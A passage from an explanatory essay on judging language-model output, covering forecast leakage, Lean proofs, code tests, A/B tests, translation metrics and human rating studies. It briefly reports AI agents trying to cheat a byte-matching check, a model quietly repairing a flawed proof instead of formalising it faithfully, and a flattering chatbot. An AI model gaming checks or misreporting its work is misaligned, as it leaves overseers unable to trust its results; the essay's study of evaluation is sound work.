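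The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek had a Brier score (the average squared penalty used in the loan backtest) of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although the two scored about the same on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge could explain part of that difference, but question difficulty could not, because both models answered the same questions.

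It is safer to use only events after the model's training cutoff, though this leaves few questions for the newest models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoff dates as guidance for users, so a model may still know about some later events. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff, or testing only on events after the model's release.

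A model can also infer the answers to some old questions from the fact that they have already been settled. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

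Search tools also leak later information, which a training cutoff does not prevent. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 settled forecasting questions and limited Google to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions from 2025, the model they tested had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With the most revealing pages, it scored 0.11. An AI judge decided which pages leaked. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade.

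Better filters reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 filtered search results still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If these leaks are independent, a forecaster that reads 50 results per question would see at least one such fact for about half of the questions, though that fact might not reveal the answer.

### How much leakage inflates the score

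The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that auditors cannot tell from these scores alone whether leakage occurred. A model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, so its forecasts can get worse with time even if it has memorised nothing. When they tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, where memory could not have helped, four still showed the pattern that auditors take for leakage.

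Their formula shows why a little memory matters so much. Suppose a leak moves the forecast a fraction w (unrelated to the weights above) of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The error shrinks to 1 − w of its former size, and the squared penalty to (1 − w)². If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the penalty was 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the penalty by three quarters, to 0.09, while full memorisation would cut it to zero. Leaks inflate scores most on surprising outcomes, where honest forecasts do worst.

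To test their methods on a known leak, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. The copy that had seen the outcomes improved its Brier score by 0.063 with 64 documents per question, and did not improve with no documents. They found one clear sign of leakage in leading models. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that older models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The other models they checked showed no significant leakage after adjusting for recency, but in that comparison the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.10.

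*Profit Mirage* (2025) compares five trading systems built on GPT-4o in two periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, when the market rose by nearly the same amount. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could have memorized only the first period. All five systems did much worse in the second. The Sharpe ratio of one system, TradingAgents, fell by 56%. This ratio measures return relative to risk. The two periods may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that memory caused the whole drop.

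Li, Wang and Ma (2026) explain in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that a long backtest overlaps the training text, while the period since the training cutoff is too short for reliable statistics. They prompted models to recall what stocks had done, then subtracted the influence of that memory from the trading decisions. For the most affected of five models, the average return over 2010–2020 fell by 67%.

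Leakage does not always matter this much. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Six of seven modern models did better than small models trained only on text from before that year. But when the modern models read central-bank documents to help forecast growth, any advantage from memory was a few percent of the forecast error. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13%, so the effect may be small or may have gone undetected.

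The cleanest remedy is to make the forecasts, or at least collect the evidence, before anyone knows the outcome. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared evidence collected before and after the event. With date-filtered searches run afterward, Google's Gemini got Brier scores as low as 0.08, far better than the prediction market, but no model beat the market with evidence saved beforehand. A bank that uses a language model to predict defaults should also make its forecasts or collect its evidence in advance, then wait for the borrowers to repay or default.

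### What can supply the new verdicts

The first argument shows that new answers need new verdicts, but not where those verdicts must come from. If the bank asks a model only for a customer's balance on a given day, the verdict s(x, a) is 1 when the answer a matches the bank's records. A program can check this for any model's answer to any past question, so the label again depends only on the input, even though the system generates text. A single letter can contain both a balance that a program can check and an explanation that it can't.

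The bank can also get a verdict from a later event, such as a customer's successful appeal, but only for letters it has sent. An AI judge can grade a new letter immediately, but the bank then needs to know how often the judge's verdicts match the officer's.

Fitzpatrick's contrast between mortgages and investment memos is therefore correct, because a memo has no stored outcome that could be used to grade a different memo. Concluding that human raters are needed also requires assuming that only a person can work out s, which is false for a balance.

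## Outputs that a program or a later event can grade

A program can grade a quoted balance, so the strong form of the claim is false. Programs now also grade much harder work, including proofs of famous conjectures and the reconstruction of a whole video game. But each kind of check leaves out something people care about, so the bank needs to know how much of a letter's quality a program or a later event could grade.

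### Comparing an output with a known answer

To check balances, the bank needs a program that finds the figure in each letter and compares it with the account record for the right date. The program has to treat "$1,240.50" and "1240.5" as the same answer. The bank can run it on all 10,000 drafts, so that month's result has no sampling error. However, the program will pass a letter that quotes the right balance and then explains it wrongly. It also depends on the account record being correct. If a customer complains that the bank lost a deposit, the record may be wrong, and the program will pass a letter that repeats the mistake.

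A comparison can also grade an entire program. Companies sell software as machine code, bytes that a computer can run but people can barely read. Decompilation reconstructs readable source code from those bytes. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes a strict version in which the new source code, built with the original tools and settings, must produce exactly the same bytes as the original program. An AI agent can repeat this check for hours without anyone grading its attempts.

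Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a three-month project to rebuild a shooting game with AI agents. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left other parts out. The reviewing agent accepted many of these changes because comments beside the code gave reasons for them. Heumann attributes these errors to the lack of any definition of "correct".

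The team then added an automatic comparison with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents first tried to cheat the check. By October 2026, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the game's functions (the small units that make up a program), and 83% matched the original byte for byte.

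A match shows that a function does what the original did, bugs included, but not that its names and comments make sense to a programmer. A mismatch is weaker evidence of an error, since two versions can behave identically and still differ by a few bytes. The check also can't measure improvements over the original. Heumann's team had wanted to modernise the game and port it to other systems, but put this off to concentrate on reproducing the original.

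### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Whoever runs the check must also confirm that the code adds no axioms and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing part of a proof.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n × n grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Both came with versions in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers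 this well beyond the certainty a journal normally demands.

Referees get tired, skim steps that look routine and sometimes disagree with each other. Lean checks every step and gives the same result each time, so it grades long proofs more reliably than any human reader. Asking more mathematicians to vote on a proof would not improve Lean's result.

That verdict applies only to the statement in the code, so someone must still decide whether it is the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for ordinary numbers, a bounded set that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. A faithful Lean version requires that the set is not empty, and concludes that it contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y in the set. Without that requirement, the statement is false, because an empty set contains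 no x. If the order is swapped, so that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high, the statement is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the swapped version, and a careless evaluator could count it as a proof of the real theorem.

Experts make such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean and reviewed every statement by hand. They then asked AI models to audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team checked and fixed. They also showed that another seven of the published papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. By October 2026, contributors to FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections.

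So the human judgement that remains is fallible, and AI can help correct it. That judgement is also reusable, unlike a verdict on a letter. Once Browning and colleagues had settled the 50 statements, a program could grade any submitted proof, and by 2 October it had accepted proofs of 40 of them.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead.

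Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. For one estimate, the written proof needs four extra derivatives and the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who wants to use an intermediate result from the written proof still has to check it.

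A Lean translation is most likely to differ from the written proof where the proof contains an error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation, so the system revised it until the mistake was gone. A teacher who graded the written proofs by whether the Lean versions passed would miss those errors.

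### Code that passes its tests

Programmers test most new software on examples, because it has no original to match and no theorem to prove. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, grades AI models with such tests. A model receives a description of a real problem and the project's code, and writes a set of changes called a patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, some of the tests failed before the original programmer's fix and must pass once the model's patch is applied. Others passed both before and after the original fix and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

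Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. The tests for a refund calculator might check that a customer who returns a $100 purchase gets $100, but include no purchase made with a voucher.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the whole set, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, and others covered so little that incomplete code could pass.

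OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Leading models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Even code that passes sound tests may be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined this in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's own staff then read 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge into its project.

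Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, which weakens that result. If half of all test-passing patches were ready to merge, there would be a one-in-16 chance that a random sample of four contained no mergeable patches. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours.

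The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used the projects' own maintainers (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

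METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. METR's figures imply a gap of about 16 points if the true value is 55%, and about 30 points if it is 81%. There is little doubt that the gap exists, though its size is uncertain.

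The maintainers rejected patches because the patches failed to solve the problem, broke other code or fell short on quality, for instance by ignoring the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. On many problems where an earlier model would have failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches fell short only on quality. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of those problems.

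METR notes that the models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) reports that AI-written fixes to one open-source project have gone from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year, though this is one maintainer's impression, without counts. The gap has probably narrowed since METR's study, but measuring the change would require asking maintainers again.

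The bank would face the same problem if it graded letters only by checking balances, case numbers and refund amounts. It couldn't tell how many bad letters had passed unless a complaints officer read some of them.

### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasts of events such as a central bank's decision on interest rates need no human grader either, provided that the model could not have learned the outcome from its training text or a search. But someone has to write a question that the event will settle, such as "Will the bank raise its main rate by 31 March?" A question like "Will the economy struggle this spring?" is too vague, because people could still disagree about the answer in June.

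The Brier score measures only the accuracy of the probability. A ten-page memo could give a good probability based on a false premise, and the score would not reveal that error, which the memo's reader would want to know about.

Single events are also weak evidence. If the true chance is 70% on every question in a series, a model that always answers 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that always answers 50% averages 0.25. But when the event does not happen, the better model does worse, with a penalty of 0.49 against 0.25. The 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the expected difference only after about 80 independent questions.

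### A/B tests

A later event can also help validate open-ended outputs such as letters, without anyone grading them. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. The bank could send replies from the old model to 5,000 customers and replies from the new model to another 5,000, then count how many write again within 30 days. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance in everything except the letters. If 20% of the first group and 18% of the second write again, the difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the new model has probably reduced repeat complaints.

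The bank should assign each customer, rather than each letter, to a model. If a customer who wrote three times got replies from different models, the bank couldn't tell which model's replies had led the customer to write again.

An A/B test measures behaviour, such as clicks, sales or return visits, and people have to decide what that behaviour means. A headline can attract clicks by promising more than the article contains. A sales assistant can increase sales by exaggerating, and the refunds may come after the test has ended. People return to a chatbot because it helped them, because it didn't solve the problem the first time, or because they enjoy its praise. OpenAI released an overly flattering model in 2025 after good A/B results. In the bank's case, a letter that confidently but wrongly refuses a refund may stop the customer from writing again, which the test would count as a success.

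The test also compares the two models without measuring an acceptance rate for either. Its average can miss rare harms. If one letter in 5,000 told a customer to ignore a fraud warning, the new model's group would contain about one such letter, which would not visibly change the total.

Random assignment also can't correct for people who refuse to take part. METR had this problem when it ran randomised trials of whether AI tools speed up programmers, measuring working time instead of asking anyone to grade code. The first trial, in early 2025, found that the tools slowed experienced programmers by 20%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more programmers declined to join the second because they did not want to work without AI. They may well have been the ones AI would have helped most, so the trial probably underestimated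 its benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

The bank's customers don't volunteer for its letters, so the bank is less likely to have this problem. But an A/B test works only if real people receive the new letters and act on them. Some of the 5,000 customers in the new model's group could miss an appeal deadline because a letter gave the wrong date, so the bank needs other evidence that the letters are good enough before it sends any.

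## Metrics that compare an answer with a reference text

Before it sends any letters, the bank could ask its complaints officers to write a good reply to each of 400 old complaints, then have a program measure how closely each new draft resembles the officers' reply. The officers' reply is a reference text, and the formula or small model that compares the two is an automatic metric. The bank could use the same 400 references for every model it tests, because each reference is tied to a complaint, whereas a verdict on an old letter can't be reused for a new one. That would restore one of the main advantages of backtesting, provided that letters closer to the reference really are better.

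Machine translation researchers have been testing that assumption for more than 20 years. They have the same problem as the bank, because most sentences have many good translations.

### How BLEU works

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. The paper's metric, BLEU, became the standard in the field.

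Suppose the reference is "Your fee will be refunded within five days", and the model's draft is "Your fee will not be refunded within five days". BLEU compares them as follows:

1. It counts how many of the draft's words also appear in the reference. Here 8 of 9 do, and this share is called precision.
2. It does the same for longer sequences. The draft shares 6 of its 8 word pairs with the reference, 4 of its 7 triples and 2 of its 6 sequences of four. Single words show whether the draft has the right content, and longer sequences show whether it reads fluently.
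3. It limits the credit for repetition, which is called clipping. The draft "fee fee fee fee" would otherwise have a word precision of 4 out of 4. Because "fee" appears only once in the reference, BLEU counts it once, which gives 1 out of 4.
4. It penalises short drafts. Every word and sequence in "Your fee will be" matches the reference, so without a penalty this fragment would get a perfect score. If the draft has c words and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c). For four words against eight, this brevity penalty is 0.37.

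The formula, as *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) sets it out, is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is the brevity penalty (1 if the draft is long enough) and p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions for sequences of one to four words. For the draft with "not" in it, this gives (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4), or 0.60. Researchers usually multiply by 100 and call it 60.

A third draft reads "We will return the charge by Friday". Only "will" matches, 1 word in 7, and no word pair matches, so p₂ is zero, which makes the score zero. (Programs that score single sentences often replace the zeros with small numbers, but the score stays very low.) If Friday is within five days, the officer might well accept this letter. BLEU gives 60 to a letter that refuses the refund, 37 to an unfinished sentence and 0 to a letter that may be fine, so the bank couldn't set a pass mark that sorts the three correctly.

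A second reference helps with the paraphrase. If an officer also writes "We will return the charge within five days", the Friday letter's score rises from 0 to 53. But the refusal still scores 60, and more references would not lower that score, because they can only add matches.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up the matches across all the texts before calculating the precisions, so one good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference has little effect on the score.

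### ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for grading summaries. A summary should include the main points, so ROUGE in its basic form measures recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the draft. ROUGE does even worse than BLEU on the bank's example. The letter that refuses the refund contains all eight of the reference's words, a recall of 100%, while the Friday letter contains only one.

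BERTScore gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. Each word in one text is then matched with the most similar word in the other, and their similarity is scored, with a maximum of 1. The average over the draft's words is the precision, the average over the reference's words is the recall, and the final score combines the two. "Return" can therefore earn credit for its similarity to "refunded". But one small word can still have little effect on the average. If the eight shared words in the refusal each have a similarity of 0.95 and "not" has 0.6, the precision is 0.91.

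COMET is a trained metric that uses a small model to predict the score a person would give a translation, based on the source text, the translation and the reference. A widely used version, COMET-22, was trained mainly on people's ratings of translations from 2017 to 2019, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). A related metric, CometKiwi, needs no reference but was trained on the same data.

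All of these metrics therefore depend on human judgement, because people either write the references or rate the examples that a metric learns from. Writing references might not save the bank time. If an officer needs ten minutes to write a reference and two minutes to judge a draft, 400 references take about 67 hours and 400 verdicts about 13. Reusing the references would save time only from the sixth model onward, and only if the metric's scores were as good as the officer's verdicts.

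### Ranking systems and grading single letters

Metrics are much better at showing the bank which of two models writes better letters overall than at showing whether one particular letter is fit to send. Researchers call the first task system-level evaluation and the second output-level or segment-level evaluation.

Suppose model A's letters are better than model B's by 4 points out of 100 on every complaint, and the metric's score for each letter has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single complaint, the metric ranks the two letters correctly only 56% of the time. When its scores are averaged over 400 complaints, it ranks the two models correctly more than 99% of the time, because the random errors mostly cancel out.

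Errors that always favour the same model do not cancel out. If the metric also gives model B an extra 6 points on every letter, perhaps because B's phrasing resembles the officers', it scores the worse letter higher 53% of the time on a single complaint. Over 400 complaints, it scores the worse model higher 92% of the time.

To evaluate a metric, researchers often calculate the correlation between its scores and human ratings, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation depends heavily on which systems are in the test. Suppose a metric's score for a whole system has a typical error of 5 points. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.89. If researchers keep only the strongest systems, whose quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.37. The metric is as accurate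 as before, but its errors are now larger than the differences in quality between the systems.

One very bad system can also make a useless metric look excellent. Suppose nine good systems have metric scores unrelated to their rater scores, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each scale. A tenth system scores 50 points lower with raters and 40 points lower on the metric. The correlation across all ten is 0.98, though the metric scores don't show which of the nine good systems is best. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that such outliers had made researchers too confident in their metrics.

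In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, concluded that the published evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, but not to grade individual texts or to evaluate anything other than translation. Using BLEU to grade single complaint letters would go against both parts of that advice.

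The problem with strong systems has worsened as translation has improved. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI developer Cohere says that two leading trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Cohere had seen the same in its own tests and used a language model as the grader instead.

### What the translation evaluations found

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the largest regular test of these metrics. Teams submit translation systems, professional annotators mark the errors in their output and score it, and the organisers check how well each metric agrees with the annotators. In 2022 the organisers subtitled their report on metrics "Stop using BLEU", because trained metrics such as COMET had done better.

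The order was reversed in 2025, when Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic graders and found that BLEU agreed with the annotators better than COMET-22 did about which systems were best. The 2026 figures below cover eight translation directions and come from Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which reprints them from that year's WMT findings.

| | Whole systems, 2025 | Single outputs, 2025 | Whole systems, 2026 | Single outputs, 2026 |
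|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| spBLEU (BLEU on parts of words) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF (sequences of letters) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| A language model as grader | 0.849 (GPT-4.1) | 0.489 | 0.924 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.736 |

The figures for whole systems are soft pairwise accuracies. This measure is close to the share of system pairs that the metric and the annotators rank in the same order, but it also accounts for how certain each ranking is. When Lavie and colleagues used the plain share instead, BLEU's figure changed only from 0.770 to 0.767. BLEU therefore picked the system that people preferred in about 77 of 100 comparisons, compared with 50 by chance.

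For single outputs, the 2025 figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric ranks as a human annotator does, including ties. BLEU scored 54%. The organisers also ran a control metric that reads only the translation, without the original text or a reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. It scored 49%. Much of the apparent skill at grading single outputs may therefore come from detecting clumsy language.

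The 2026 figures for single outputs are correlations between differences in scores, so they aren't comparable with the 2025 column. The figures for whole systems use the same measure in both years but cover different languages and systems, so their rise doesn't prove that metrics improved. Within 2026, the language model scores clearly higher than every metric in the table, especially on single outputs. In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored lower than the metrics on single outputs.

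Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the older metrics did so well in 2025. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, used longer passages than in earlier years, and included more languages of very different kinds. They also found that automatic graders in general still had serious weaknesses. For example, some gave high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the original.

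Poor references are another source of error. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations were in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. For English to Russian, annotators ranked the professional reference between 9th and 11th out of 19. BLEU's agreement with annotators on whole systems was 0.15 lower where references were weak than where they were strong. If the references are letters by the bank's officers, a model that writes better letters would lose points for its improvements.

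WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 evaluation would be machine translations that people had corrected or that had gone through automatic selection and review. This reduces the human work per reference, but it may favour systems that write like the ones that produced the references.

All these results probably overstate how well the metrics would work for the bank. A translation has to keep the meaning of the original, which limits how much two good versions can differ, while two good replies to a complaint can offer different remedies.

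### Choosing outputs by their score

Developers also use metrics to improve their systems. In re-ranking, a translation system produces many candidate translations, for example 100, scores each with a metric such as CometKiwi and submits the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the model to produce outputs that score well. Both methods can improve quality, but scores on that metric will then overstate the improvement.

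Suppose the true quality of a model's 100 candidate translations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the highest score will be about 12.5 points above the average. Quality accounts for only 9/25 of the variance in the scores, and for the same share of that gain, so the chosen translation is about 4.5 points better than average. The other 8 points are metric error.

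If a rival system submits its first attempt and is truly 6 points better than the first system's average, it will appear 6.5 points worse than the re-ranked translation even though it is 1.5 points better.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems by automatic metrics. They warned that these rankings might favour systems that re-rank their outputs, and that the human evaluation would replace them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair in the automatic rankings, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues took this as evidence that the automatic scores were biased. It was still a good system, and the best in the restricted category for smaller, openly available models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation,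 finishing in the top group in 14 language pairs.

Lavie and colleagues tested the explanation by repeating their analysis using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with the annotators rose from 0.709 to 0.770, which closed its gap with BLEU. BLEU's agreement hardly changed, presumably because few developers now tune their systems to it. This lack of tuning partly explains why BLEU, the older metric, did better than COMET in 2025.

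Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that was used in its training. The bank could find this hard to check, since it may not know which metrics the supplier of its language model used. Its staff could also cause the same problem by trying 50 versions of the instructions to the model and keeping the one with the highest BLEU score. As with the 20 changes to the loan model, the chosen version would need a fresh test, ideally with an officer's verdicts.

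### Where metrics remain useful

Once the references exist, a program can calculate BLEU for 10,000 letters in seconds at almost no cost, so the bank can run it after every change to the system. The same letters also get the same score every time. In contrast, when Tencent's AI judge scored translations ten times each, the standard deviation of a translation's scores averaged about 3 points out of 100.

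Metrics are good at catching large regressions, meaning changes that make a system much worse. If the average BLEU score falls from 40 to 15 after a software update, something has probably broken. Small differences are less informative. Lavie and colleagues found that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning it would probably persist with other texts. But the gap must be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that annotators would agree with BLEU and also find a significant difference. A gap between those two figures can be real but too small for people to notice. They add that these thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

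An average can hide occasional very bad outputs, and metrics are not very good at identifying them individually. For several languages in the 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues checked which graders could identify the translations that an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which falls when a grader misses one of these translations or wrongly flags another. For English to Serbian, a second annotator scored 86%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%. Some systems had written Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic. A very short program could catch that mistake, so the bank should check for known failures directly instead of relying on a general metric to find them.

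Metrics also work better on narrow tasks, which have few acceptable wordings, so a low score is more likely to mean an error. If the bank uses a model to transcribe phone calls, or to fill in a standard letter with two or three optional paragraphs, an output that differs from the reference is usually wrong.

Even a metric that ranks every model correctly would not give the bank an acceptance rate. A BLEU score of 45 does not mean that 45% of the letters are acceptable. To learn what acceptance rate the score corresponds to, the bank must have officers judge some of the letters. A metric can still reduce the number of letters they need to judge, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares metrics by how much of this work they save.

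## How human rating is done, and how much raters disagree

Collecting officers' verdicts takes planning, because qualified people often disagree about the same letter and their answers depend partly on how the bank asks.

### Running a rating study

The bank first writes down what it means by quality. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines 284 papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, and finds that the qualities they rated varied widely between studies. Raters often judged stories on coherence and answers to questions on correctness. The bank wants an acceptance rate, so it has to say whether "accept" means sending the letter unchanged or sending it after fixing a typo, since officers might interpret the word differently.

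The bank then draws complaints at random and runs every model on the same ones. Officers need everything they would have when answering a real customer, including the account record, or they can't spot a wrong balance. The bank should also take one letter each from many customers rather than whole correspondences with a few. Evidence for this comes from translation, where Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, simulated several ways to allocate 900 sentence ratings. The scores were most accurate when raters marked only three consecutive sentences per document and so covered more documents.

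The raters should come from the group whose acceptance defines quality, such as complaints officers for the bank's letters or doctors for medical advice. The bank trains its raters on letters that senior officers have already discussed and gives them written guidelines with examples of borderline cases. In a pilot, five officers might grade the same 40 letters so the bank can see where they differ and ask why.

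The bank will probably have to rewrite its guidelines after the pilot. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the outputs they see. An officer may not think to prohibit letters that blame the customer until a model writes one. Verdicts from the pilot follow the old guidelines, so the bank shouldn't mix them with later verdicts.

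In the main study, officers shouldn't know which model wrote a letter, and each should see the letters in a different random order. If they graded all of one model's letters on Monday and all of another's on Friday, the bank couldn't tell whether a difference in grades came from the models or from the officers' moods. The bank could also mix in letters written by its own staff, as METR did with human patches, to find out how often officers accept those. Each officer records a verdict and a reason without talking to the others, and the bank notes who gave which verdict.

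The bank needs to pay for a third officer's verdict only when the first two disagree, because otherwise it can't change the majority. With agreement on 85% of letters, this takes 2.15 verdicts per letter on average and gives the same majority verdicts as always asking three officers. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) tested similar rules on a task where people judged whether one passage paraphrased another. Adding raters until enough agreed gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than using a fixed number for every item.

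The way the bank combines the verdicts can change the result. Suppose every letter in a sample is borderline, so that 60% of all qualified officers would accept it. The average of the verdicts will be about 60% however many officers take part. But a majority vote would pass 64.8% of the letters with three officers, 68.3% with five, and nearly all of them with a very large panel. If the bank wants to know how often an officer would accept a letter, it should average the verdicts. Majority votes are better suited to deciding what to do with a particular letter.

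### Scales, comparisons, rubrics and error marking

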